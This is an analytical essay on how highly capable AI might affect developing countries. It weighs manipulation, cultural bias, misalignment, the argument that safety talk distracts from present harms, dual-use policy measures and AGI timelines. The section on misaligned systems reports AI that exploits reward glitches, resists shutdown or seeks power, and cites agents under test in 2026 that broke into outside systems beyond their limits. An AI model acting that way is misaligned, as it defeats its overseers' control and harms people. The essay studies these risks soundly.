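The claim about trust is better supported. Abungu and colleagues relied partly on a 2023 survey that found more trust in AI in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in rich countries. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger survey by the same lead researcher, covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI, against two in five in advanced ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025). Gillespie attributes the gap to the greater relative benefits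 AI offers in emerging economies. A farmer with no agronomist nearby has more to gain from a chatbot than one who can phone an expert, so her trust may be reasonable, though it could still make her easier to mislead.

It is less clear whether high trust goes with low understanding. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, in The New Times, reported that in the same survey 64% of people in emerging economies rated themselves as AI-literate, compared with 46% in advanced economies, and 50% reported some training, compared with 32%. But people are poor judges of their own knowledge, and Gillespie and colleagues surveyed online panels, which leave out anyone without internet access. In South Africa, the Global Center on AI Governance and a national social attitudes survey found that around two-thirds of people had a very limited understanding of what "AI" refers to. Both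 findings could be accurate if online panels mostly reach people who already use AI.

The claim about schooling is the weakest part of the manipulation argument. Abungu and colleagues contrast an adult literacy rate of 66% in sub-Saharan Africa with a world average of 89%, citing a safari company's charitable foundation for both figures. They then reason by analogy from research on misinformation, where the findings conflict. The review *Disinformation, Psychosocial Vulnerability, and Media Trust in the Digital Era* supports them, reporting that less educated people tend to be more susceptible. But *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, a study of five countries including Mexico, found almost no relationship between education and believing false claims, and no significant one in any single country. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, which combined 31 studies,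 found that people with stronger analytical thinking were better at telling true news from false. Schooling may build that skill, but years of schooling are only a rough measure of it.

### Culture

Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge its answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. In a variant, another AI judges the answers against written principles. Abungu and colleagues argue that both methods pass on the values of the people who judge the answers or write the principles, and that models also learn from internet text that over-represents the West. More capable models would spread these values further, because businesses and governments would use them for far more of their work.

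They cite a study in which the values OpenAI's models expressed became much more secular between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a change the researchers attributed to human feedback. Another study found language models "clearly biased" against poorer places, including most of Africa. Both results describe what old models wrote. The main evidence they offer that using such models changes people's own values is the precedent of American television, which influenced how people abroad see social relationships. The persuasion experiments suggest that a chatbot can change opinions but that most of the change fades. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make it last.

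Developers could train models further on local material, but Abungu and colleagues doubt this would work, because they think it is very hard to change what a model has learned to treat as wrong. Their claim seems too strong for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards that developers trained in. Less noticeable assumptions may be harder to fix. If a model advising on an inheritance dispute takes "family" to mean a couple and their children, a developer may not notice until someone in a village with different customs complains. As Chinese models spread, a ministry in Dakar may also end up choosing between two sets of foreign assumptions.

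AI can help preserve endangered languages, but a language can survive while its speakers' values lose influence in every institution they deal with.

### Misaligned systems

The last channel breaks the pattern. It needs no weak court or trusting public, because the danger lies in the system itself.

Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour they want, but it is hard to specify a reward that captures everything they care about. Human judges may also reward an answer that looks good but is wrong. A system can therefore learn a goal its developers did not intend. Abungu and colleagues fear that a capable enough system would then do whatever helped it reach that goal, such as avoid shutdown, gather resources and gain power over people, and that in the worst case no one would survive.

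Their direct evidence is modest, consisting of AI systems that won games by exploiting glitches instead of playing well. The break-ins by agents under test in 2026 are more serious. Those agents did damage outside the limits their developers had set, but that is still far from seeking power over humanity, and the claim that AI will go from one to the other remains a forecast.

If the forecast is right, extinction differs from the other risks because a government cannot avoid it by refusing to use the technology. It can limit surveillance by not buying the cameras, and it can keep a biased chatbot out of its schools. But a village in Chad that has never had electricity would face the same danger of extinction as San Francisco, where many of the people building these systems live. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, had already asked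 what countries that do not build the technology could do about such a risk.

However, everyone shares this risk, so it gives a poor country no more reason to act than a rich one. Abungu and colleagues do identify an injustice specific to these countries, since their people would die from a technology that others built and mostly profited from. They also count the loss of all future generations as a harm, and note that many ethnic communities in these countries traditionally value care for descendants. These points make the outcome worse but no easier to prevent.

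Whether a country should join diplomacy to prevent an AI catastrophe depends on how much its participation would reduce the risk, as well as on how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance that AI kills everyone is 1%, and a country of 20 million people could reduce that chance by one part in a million through diplomacy. On average, this would save 80 lives worldwide (8 billion × 1% × one millionth), but only a fifth of a life at home. A minister who answers to voters could easily save more lives at home with vaccines. Now suppose a coalition could reduce the chance by one part in a thousand. The same country could then expect to save 200 of its own people, but it would get that benefit even if it stayed away and let the others do the work. Before deciding whether to send anyone, the minister therefore needs to know how much influence the coalition would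 have and whether it would fall apart without her country.

### Adapting in time

Many possible disasters fall short of extinction, and the poor may well suffer more from them. Tombe and Kilungu make a version of this argument in *Priorities for Africa*, where they describe the continent as more exposed to AI's harms and as having limited infrastructure and influence.

If a model that can find and exploit software flaws becomes cheap enough for criminals, both rich and developing countries will suffer attacks, but rich countries have more engineers to repair systems, more backups and more agencies to warn the public. In a country with a few dozen qualified engineers, an attack that shuts down part of the power grid may leave people without electricity for weeks. A pathogen designed with AI's help would likewise strain clinics, laboratories and supply chains that already struggle with ordinary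 outbreaks.

Governments can easily adopt some defences from abroad by installing software patches, copying security procedures or buying protective services, though buying creates a new dependence. A competent health agency that the public trusts is much harder to import. Anthropic expected other companies to match its restricted cyber model within a short time, and few governments anywhere could build a working cybersecurity agency that quickly.

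Being poor also offers some protection. Ransomware cannot lock a paper land register, and people in a district without internet access are hard to reach with chatbots. The most exposed countries may be those that have digitised quickly without building adequate defences. An attack on Kenya's mobile money could stop people buying food, while a similar attack in Chad would affect fewer people.

AI companies and the governments that oversee them cannot judge an open-weight model safe to release just because banks and hospitals at home can cope, since the model will reach Kampala too. Developing countries can do most of their preparation by training engineers, keeping backups and strengthening clinics. They would want to do these things without any forecast about AI, although the forecast may affect how quickly they do them.

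### What the "highly capable" premise adds

Abungu and colleagues concede that there is "a fair chance" current systems could already cause some version of the harms they describe. But they insist that concern about AI in general is not enough, and that these countries need to focus on highly capable AI. This is much truer of some channels than of others.

A takeover by misaligned AI would require abilities that present systems lack, including the ability to pursue a plan for a long time. More autonomous AI would also bring a real change to repression, because agents could replace the people who carry out surveillance and weapons could operate without soldiers. But governments can already use facial recognition and monitor social media, and a country that cannot restrain its police from using today's tools is unlikely to restrain them from using better ones.

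Greater capability now adds rather little to the risk of manipulation, because models available in 2025 and 2026 already out-argued expert humans. Akbulut and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which increasing model size was not a main source of persuasive power. An electoral commission worried about chatbots already has enough reason to act, based on the models it can test today. Greater capability affects cultural harm mostly through wider use. A better model might even do less harm if it had enough information about local customs to follow them when asked.

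The case for engaging internationally also depends on doubts about domestic rules. People can get around a ban on foreign software with a virtual private network, which disguises where they are connecting from, and governments short of money and expertise will struggle to police AI use. These are good reasons to doubt that a country could keep a dangerous chatbot out, but much weaker reasons to give up on domestic law where the state itself is the user. An independent court can order a police force to stop scanning faces at protests, and a virtual private network would not help the police evade that order.

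### Whether it holds for 130 countries

Some of the evidence covers very few countries. The 2023 trust survey that Abungu and colleagues cite found high trust in four countries, including China, which is not among their 130. They infer that many other countries are probably similar. The 2025 survey makes this more plausible for the emerging economies it covered, but it leaves out most of the 130. Akbulut and colleagues warn that results from one place may not hold in another, and this applies as much to generalizing from India to Bolivia as from Britain to India.

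A country with one of these weaknesses also doesn't always have the others. India has high trust in AI but a large pool of engineers. Chad has little of the connectivity that would expose its people to a persuasive chatbot. Cai and Guan argue that concentrated infrastructure, capital and models are widening the differences among countries of the Global South, and they treat Pacific and Caribbean island states as a separate type. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues more generally that the effect of more capable AI on poorer countries depends on which constraints hold each one back.

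The six channels are therefore more useful as a checklist than as a finding about any particular country. Abungu and colleagues' first recommendation is that governments appoint expert groups to study highly capable AI specifically, and these groups could do the checking. In Kenya, such a group might spend most of its time on mobile money and election chatbots. If a country's president has just bought a surveillance system, the group would probably have to be based in a university to be independent of the government.

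## The case that these questions are a distraction

If a country with few experts assigns some of them to study highly capable AI, they may do less work on a privacy regulation or a hospital's computer system. People who call superintelligence a distraction object to what a government gives up to discuss it, and rarely claim that it is impossible. They make four independent arguments: present harms are certain and fall on the poor; staff, money and political time are scarce; the companies and states with the most to gain set the agenda; and applied AI offers developing countries more than any debate on AGI.

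### Harms that have already begun

*Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* argues that others look for existential risks in too few places, rather than simply dismissing such risks as a rich country's worry. Singh and Vale wrote the essay around 2021 for the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. Writers on the subject usually define an existential risk as one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. But whether a hazard such as a superintelligence or an asteroid destroys a community also depends on how exposed and vulnerable the community is. A drought that raises bread prices in one country can cause a famine in another. On this view, slow events that work through markets and weak institutions can also be existential for the people they hit.

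The essay describes three hazards of this kind. The military hazard is that rich countries develop AI weapons that armies then use in the Middle East and Africa. The economic hazard is that firms that automate may stop sending work abroad. Singh and Vale cite a 2021 press report that call centres' use of chatbots had risen from less than 10% of the time before the pandemic to almost 25%. The environmental hazard comes from mining and electronic waste, which do more damage where regulators have little money.

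Singh and Vale also draw on Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the subject widely known. Bostrom counts it as an existential failure if humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale argue that this description should cover a world that avoided hostile superintelligence but left vulnerable populations in misery and ecological collapse.

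This argument is more convincing as a claim about justice than as a claim about the size of the risks. Singh and Vale say that the risks to poorer countries are as large as those Bostrom describes, but they give no estimate of the lives at stake. Mass unemployment in Manila would be terrible, but not comparable to extinction. Some of the harms are also forecasts, like those in the superintelligence literature, though over a shorter period. For example, the essay says that automation will probably leave large parts of some populations without income. Abungu and colleagues also cite automated outsourcing and AI weapons, but as reasons for poorer countries to pay more attention to highly capable AI, so the two sides can give a ministry opposite advice about the same harms.

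Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), an international group of ethicists that includes one at the University of Ghana, express a similar idea with a formula from hazard analysis. In *AI and the falling sky*, they define risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. Because the three are multiplied, halving a country's vulnerability reduces its risk as much as halving the hazard. By this formula, the training and backups that a government wants anyway also count as protection against advanced AI.

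Jecker and colleagues think talk of extinction diverts attention from biased algorithms, false statements that models present as fact, the displacement of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy. In a preliminary study they cite, GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They also count being left out of the data as a harm. In 2018, an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while in Mozambique, where about 90% of people had no internet access, the average household generated none. Systems trained on such data will have very little information about Mozambicans.

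But most of the best-documented cases come from rich countries. Chinasa Okolo, who studies AI governance in Africa and works for the United Nations' digital office, notes that databases of AI incidents give little context on problems outside Western countries (Okolo (2026), in *Multilateralism*). Present harms to the poor certainly occur, but nobody has counted them well enough for a ministry in Maputo to know which one to tackle first.

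*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the preconditions for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, has appeared, and that governments should first deal with job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power. In 2026, after the paper was published, AI agents broke into outside computers during tests. This was not an intelligence explosion, but it makes it harder to argue that fears about control rest only on speculation.

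### Too few people for the work at hand

Lesotho passed a data protection act in 2011, but more than a decade later it still had not appointed the commission to enforce it, according to Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa*. Kenya's data protection office expected a resource gap of 76% if the government kept to its budget plans (Future of Privacy Forum, 2022). South Africa has one of the best-resourced regulators on the continent, yet an official there said that companies report "only a fraction" of incidents and that the regulator lacks the staff to enforce the law (Mawson, 2025, *Firms under-report POPIA breaches as cyber attacks rise*).

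These examples support the argument that an office this thinly staffed has nobody to spare. They don't show that talk of superintelligence caused the shortage, as people sometimes conclude, since Lesotho's commission stood empty for years before ministries had heard of ChatGPT. If a ministry with four people working on AI assigns two of them to prepare for safety talks for a month, it uses two of its 48 person-months a year, or about 4%. But if a bill is in committee that month, the next chance to amend it may be years away.

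Political attention may be even scarcer than staff. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that people take cues from each other on what to worry about, so a frightening subject can crowd out others without anyone deciding that it should. They compare extinction by AI with a large asteroid strike, which has happened before and would be catastrophic, but governments spend relatively little on that risk because other dangers are more likely.

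Richards and colleagues also object to reasoning they compare to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a government treats extinction as infinitely bad, any chance of it above zero outweighs everything else in the budget, however much malaria or hunger there is. No finance minister could set priorities that way. This is a good reply to anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but not to a minister who treats the harm as very large but finite.

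### Who gains from the debate

The executives who warn most loudly about superintelligence also run the companies trying to build it. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, attributes much of the subject's prominence to this. He argues that when executives make a hypothetical catastrophe the centre of public debate, they can present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who deserve large investment and light regulation, while the public hears less about the warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm controls. He also points to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and whose donors have funded much of the research on extinction risk. In his view, this money and access to government did more to spread the idea than any agreement among experts.

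Jecker and colleagues describe the problem as a conflict of interest, in which a secondary interest such as profit distorts someone's judgement about a primary one. In their companion article, *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues say they would start with the power of the technology giants. They also cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, of which more than a third came from the United States and Britain and none from Africa or South America.

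*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) argues that proposals to pause AI development or to create an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency would protect large companies in rich countries and hold back newcomers elsewhere. A licensing system that suits the European Union could also prevent a start-up in Nairobi from opening. LaForge, an analyst at the American think tank New America, cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% from Latin America and Africa. He wants governments to give the risks that matter to developing countries the same weight as misuse and loss of control.

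Officials have good reason to seek independent advice when a company profits from fear of superintelligence, but the company's motives do not show whether the danger is real. Many of the people who signed the best-known warning, in 2023, were academics with no model to sell. Companies in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played down the dangers of their products, so it would be odd if alarm were always the profitable strategy in AI.

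Ignoring superintelligence would not free a ministry from corporate influence, because companies promote applied AI too. Okolo says Meta helped draft national AI strategies in Africa, including Nigeria's, and that large technology companies press governments to weaken privacy rules. She warns that they use "AI for development" to reach new customers and data. A company may offer a low price for the first couple of years, after which the government can no longer afford the system, or it may include contract clauses that give it access to sensitive data. Officials who distrust a company's warnings about the future should be equally careful with its applied projects, such as a pilot for farmers.

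### What applied AI offers instead

LaForge calls the main worry of many developing countries "missed use", meaning that they might not get the benefits AI could bring to farming, health and education. Countries with large AI industries worry more about misuse. Where there is one doctor for thousands of people, going without a diagnostic tool may do more harm than using one that sometimes fails.

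Akash Kapur, also at New America, develops the positive side of this argument in *AGI vs. AAI* (2025), contrasting Silicon Valley's pursuit of AGI with the "applied AI" he sees much of the Global South adopting. An applied system is judged by whether it solves a practical problem on a patchy 4G connection or a refurbished phone. PlantVillage Nuru helps Kenyan farmers diagnose crop diseases offline. Lelapa AI, in South Africa, trains small language models for at least 13 African languages, and EqualyzAI runs chatbots that translate into Hausa and Yoruba for customers in Nigeria.

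Limited money also pushes developing countries toward applying AI rather than competing at the frontier. Four American companies planned to spend about $320 billion on AI in 2025, more than the combined health spending of all 55 African Union members, according to Financial Times figures cited by Kapur. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that high-income countries have 17% of the world's people but receive 91% of venture capital funding. It adds that open-source technology lets other countries adapt AI without rebuilding its foundations. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* also holds that the best opportunity for low- and middle-income countries lies mostly outside frontier competition. Many governments already put applied AI first in their national plans.

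Kapur admits that it is unclear how many people use these tools, and that critics see some of the enthusiasm as hype that serves a country's wish for prestige. *From promise to practice*, by the IGC, a research centre that advises governments on growth, recommends a more cautious approach, in which governments start with low-risk uses that solve real problems, rely on local evidence, and know when to end a project.

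This argument is incomplete as a case against discussing superintelligence. Hardly anyone proposes that Kenya build AGI, so the cost of building it has little bearing on whether Kenya should prepare for AGI that someone else builds. Kapur compares two ways of developing technology and does not claim that pursuing AGI is necessarily misguided. Applied AI is also not fully separate from frontier AI. Kapur notes that many developers in the Global South adapt models from Meta's Llama series to languages such as Kiswahili and Hindi. A farming helpline built this way depends on what a frontier company chose to release, and a later rule against releasing such models would affect it.

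Applied AI provides a high standard for comparison. A government that spends a month on superintelligence should be able to name a result it expects, as it could if it had spent the month getting a crop-disease tool to another district.

### The argument in premises

Together, these complaints form what philosophers call the distraction argument. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a well-known version from 2023, when the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets the argument out formally to test each step. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads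 politicians to write laws about future systems. The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. The argument concludes that talk of existential risk does distract from those harms.

That conclusion does not yet tell a government what to do, since a distraction could still be worth its cost. A ministry deciding whether to work on advanced AI needs a longer version:

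1. Present harms and needs are serious, and officials could reduce them with more attention.
2. Attention to advanced AI reduces the attention that officials give to those harms and needs. (This is the empirical premise.)
3. What a country loses in this way is worth more than what it gains from attention to advanced AI.
4. So the government should not spend its attention on advanced AI now.

The first premise is easy to accept. The second is the claim of distraction, and if it is false, the argument fails regardless of one's views on superintelligence. The third depends on when advanced AI will arrive and whether the country can influence it.

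Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains that better than fear does. They also doubt that politicians have neglected present harms to focus on future ones. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing.

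Nearly all the paper's evidence comes from the United States. One of its co-authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so the paper also has an interested party among its authors.

### What happened to attention in 2023

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on an analysis from late 2023 for the claim that attention has not shifted away from present harms. Concern about extinction had grown quickly that spring, after the release of GPT-4 and several public warnings. The analyst, who worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the existential-risk side, examined five kinds of evidence for signs that present harms had lost attention as a result.

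President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks, and was the main policy evidence that extreme risks had not crowded out other concerns. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and privacy. However, three of the four roundtables on risk at the AI safety summit in Britain that November concerned subjects linked to extinction. The analyst accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but considered it weaker than the evidence from the executive order because an international meeting naturally discusses global dangers.

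O'Sullivan agrees that the same executive order mentions civil rights and labour, but says it placed its most forceful obligations on developers of very large models. Looking at which rules had force, as he does, is a better way to tell whether workers gained any protection than counting the subjects the order covered, as the analyst did. Still, the order might have offered workers no more protection even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

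Google searches for prominent critics of present harms, and for their organisations, were about as common after the spring of 2023 as before, or more common. The analyst also used a statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches on 14 other topics. For ten of them, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model estimated an increase in searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, and a decrease of 0.3 standard deviations for "copyright" and 0.1 for "AI ethics". A shift of 0.3 is roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The model assumes that no hidden cause drives both kinds of search, which the analyst admitted is not accurate.

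Critics who focused on present harms also gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the wave of concern about extinction as they had before it, and at least three saw their counts jump suddenly.

Funding for work on present harms also held up. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, up from a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so these figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a gradual decline.

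The last of the five strands, and the only one that includes poor countries, is a comparison with environmental policy, where climate change could have distracted governments from air pollution. The analyst cites an expert's view that it did not, because rich countries turned to the climate after they had dealt with the worst of their air pollution, and poor countries never forgot about theirs. However, over three decades, air pollution's share of deaths fell worldwide but not in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and in poorer countries exposure to dirty outdoor air had not improved in the last ten years. Although this could have happened without any distraction, it makes the comparison the least reassuring of the five strands.

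The analyst came to doubt that the question of distraction was important. If people agreed on how large each risk was, they would have no need to argue about distraction, and until they agree, that argument may be impossible to settle. This reasoning makes sense for a debate among researchers but helps a small ministry much less, because even a ministry that accepted the risk as large would still have to decide how to use its staff.

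### Newer tests and missing data

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, ran three better-controlled experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various outcomes, including by how capable AI was of causing them and how serious they would be.

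The catastrophic headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. One result favoured the distraction argument. In the second experiment, these readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

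This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make readers care less about bias or job losses. But a ministry faces a tradeoff that a reader rating both dangers highly does not, because assigning an engineer to one project takes her away from another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

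The AI summits offer some evidence about institutions. The 2023 British summit put existential risk first, but the AI Now Institute (2026), a critic of that agenda, says the summit "ended up spurring heated debate" about refocusing on existing harms. At the 2024 Seoul summit, however, governments narrowed safety to malicious and severe risks, according to Bot Populi's *AI regulation talk*, although Global South countries wanted innovation and inclusion on the next meeting's agenda.

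The summits then largely moved away from safety. If the focus on extinction had been displacing present harms, those harms should have received more attention after the shift. Instead, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that India's summit in February 2026 turned towards innovation and national AI champions, that organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions, and that solidarity and societal impact seemed to have been "fully sidelined". This suggests that commercial promotion may compete with work on present harms more than safety does. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from one series of meetings and American policy changed over the same period.

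None of this evidence measures what happens inside a ministry in a developing country, and even basic facts are hard to find. An OECD (2026) questionnaire asks governments whether their AI strategy has its own budget line and whether a dedicated body coordinates AI policy. The answers range from "no" to "implemented", so they will show which countries have such a body but not how many people it employs. Without staffing numbers, nobody can say how much of a typical team's year a round of safety talks would take up.

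In countries at an early stage of AI policy, progress often depends on donors or universities, according to Tech Labari's *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (2025). A donor with a strong interest in one subject may set the agenda for a ministry that has no budget of its own. Even when a donor pays for a workshop on frontier AI, the officials who attend lose working days that they could have spent on other issues.

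A researcher could test whether these questions distract from domestic work by asking a dozen ministries to record staff time before, during and after a round of international talks, and by checking which domestic projects slipped. Comparing countries that joined the talks with those that stayed away would be less reliable, because governments with more staff are more likely to join. Until someone runs such a test, the claim of distraction is poorly supported for the public but highly plausible for the smallest ministries, where the few staff who attend talks have fewer hours for other work.

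### Measures that serve both ends

In *Pitting Existential Risks Against Near-Term AI Risks is a False Dichotomy*, Heather Ashby, an American foreign policy specialist, argues that governments should deal with both kinds of risk. She suggests doing so through the United Nations and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states. She rejects the idea that limited resources force a choice, but she does not show how a small government would pay for both. This reply is stronger when it names individual measures that address both kinds of risk, so that a government does not have to pay for each separately.

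How people define AI safety affects which measures they notice. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that if the term covers only future catastrophes, research on present harms counts as safety work only when someone can show it also reduces catastrophic risk. It adds that companies could then talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

Richards and colleagues accept that some work serves both purposes, such as keeping autonomous AI out of the command of nuclear weapons or detecting manipulative behaviour in models. But they argue that making extinction a priority may weaken work on known harms, while work on known harms does not weaken protection against extinction. They add that the two aims can conflict directly. For example, limits on releasing models openly might help prevent an AI system from escaping control, but could reduce transparency and protect monopolies. Such limits would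 also remove the fallback of a country that keeps an open-weight model in case a foreign company cuts it off.

The table sorts six measures by what they would do for a developing country.

| Measure | Helps with | Use against present harms | Use as AI advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Both | Shows which systems fail and whom they hurt | Records agents that exceed their instructions |
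| Cyber defence | Both | Reduces theft and ransomware | Limits damage from attacks that AI carries out |
| Procurement rules | Both, but mainly present harms | Control costs and access to data | Require activity logs, an off switch and a backup model |
| Evaluation capacity | Both, if staff test local uses | Finds errors in local languages and services | Helps officials judge companies' safety claims |
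| Compute treaties | Advanced AI | Little, and they may hold back local firms | Track or limit the largest training runs |
| Superintelligence limits | Advanced AI | None directly | Ban or delay systems that people may not be able to control |

Incident reporting is easier to announce than to run. South Africa already requires companies to report data breaches, but most incidents still do not reach the regulator. A new form for AI incidents would probably fare no better unless the regulator had staff with time to read the reports and follow up with companies that did not file them. If it has the staff, adding a question about whether an AI agent acted outside its instructions would take almost no extra work.

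Cyber defence is the clearest example of a measure that addresses both existing threats and autonomous AI, because patches and offline backups protect a bank whether the attacker is a teenager, a criminal group or an AI agent.

In procurement, one lawyer can work on both problems in the same contract. A price cap or a right to leave would address Okolo's concern about prices that rise after two years, and the right to leave would also help if a foreign government suspended the model. She mentions a health data partnership that would have given the United States access to sensitive Kenyan data for decades, a term that better contract review might have caught. Activity logs and an off switch would matter a great deal for an agent that pays pensions, though they matter little for a translation tool.

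Evaluating everyday AI tools and evaluating frontier models require mostly different resources. A government can test a clinic's Hausa chatbot with nurses, Hausa speakers and a list of realistic questions. Testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a biological weapon requires rare specialists, secure facilities and the developer's cooperation. A small country would do well to start with the clinic test and read the results of frontier tests done elsewhere. If a donor offers to pay only for a frontier laboratory, the ministry may get an institute that cannot check whether a hospital's chatbot works.

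The "false choice" reply largely succeeds for measures that address both present harms and advanced AI, but it also supports part of the sceptics' case. Richards and colleagues say that nobody needs to invoke superintelligence to justify work on manipulation, and the same is true of backups and better contracts. An official who does all this to reduce present harms will be partly prepared for advanced AI without ever having discussed it. The debate on superintelligence can then change little except which of these jobs she does first.

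Present harms would not justify either a compute treaty or limits on superintelligence, and the two make very different demands on a ministry. One official could read a proposed text on superintelligence limits in a week and advise her minister whether to sign. A compute treaty could take years to negotiate and would need people who understand both chips and trade law. If LaForge is right that such agreements tend to protect the companies already ahead, a country that stayed out of the negotiations to save staff might later find that the treaty restricted which chips its own firms could buy.

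## How soon advanced AI would change poor economies

Whether a country should assign staff to such negotiations depends partly on how much time it has. That depends on when AI anywhere becomes able to do a certain kind of work, and on how long it then takes for that ability to start changing wages, prices or public services in a poor country. With electricity, this delay lasted decades. It could be much shorter for a country that relies on income from selling the work that AI learns to do.

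### When the ability first exists

Forecasts of AGI published in 2026 range from about 2028 to about 2050, and much of the gap comes from differing definitions of AGI. On Metaculus, a forecasting website where users build track records, the community estimate in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system only has to pass a short list of tests, including a school mathematics exam and a video game. The stronger one must also pass as human during two hours of questioning by people trying to expose it as a machine, and direct a robot to assemble a model car.

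The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher bar for AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, and the median "superforecaster" (someone with a strong forecasting record) in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the expert forecast amounts to roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The institute has warned that, judging by recent benchmark results, its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

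The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks the length of task that an AI agent can finish alone. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. At that rate, an agent that can do a task that takes a person two days could do one that takes about three weeks a year later. But researchers measure this trend mostly on software tasks, and it may not carry over to other work, such as settling a land dispute.

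For many poor countries, the arrival of AGI is probably the wrong date to watch. A call centre can lose its contracts once AI handles refunds and lost passwords for less than the centre charges, which could happen long before AI matches people at everything.

### From first use to common use

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity took 40 and the internet 20, while ChatGPT took months. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, more than 70% of its traffic came from the United States. Within six months, half came from middle-income countries.

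Most people in developing countries still do not use AI chatbots. By April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. Because these figures cover only internet users, the share of the whole population in the poorest countries was even smaller. The figures are well over a year old and leave out people who used only other chatbots, but a gap this wide is unlikely to have closed.

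Getting access to advanced models adds little to the delay before AI changes poor economies. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by months, so a software firm in Nairobi that can pay for the hardware can soon use a model nearly as good as the best. This may not last, since the World Bank reports that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020.

Evidence on AI adoption by firms is mixed. The World Bank finds that adoption among firms in developing countries has surged to match the rate in the United States, but also that these countries still lag, with wider gaps for small firms and more complex uses. Survey coverage may partly explain this. The Bank's survey of AI adoption covered formal firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and services, including 777 in Nigeria and 360 in Kenya. It excluded farms, market stalls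 and unregistered workshops. A firm that uses a chatbot to draft emails can also count as an adopter long before AI changes what it produces. Factories likewise had to rearrange their floors before they benefited from electric power, and offices took years to reorganise around computers.

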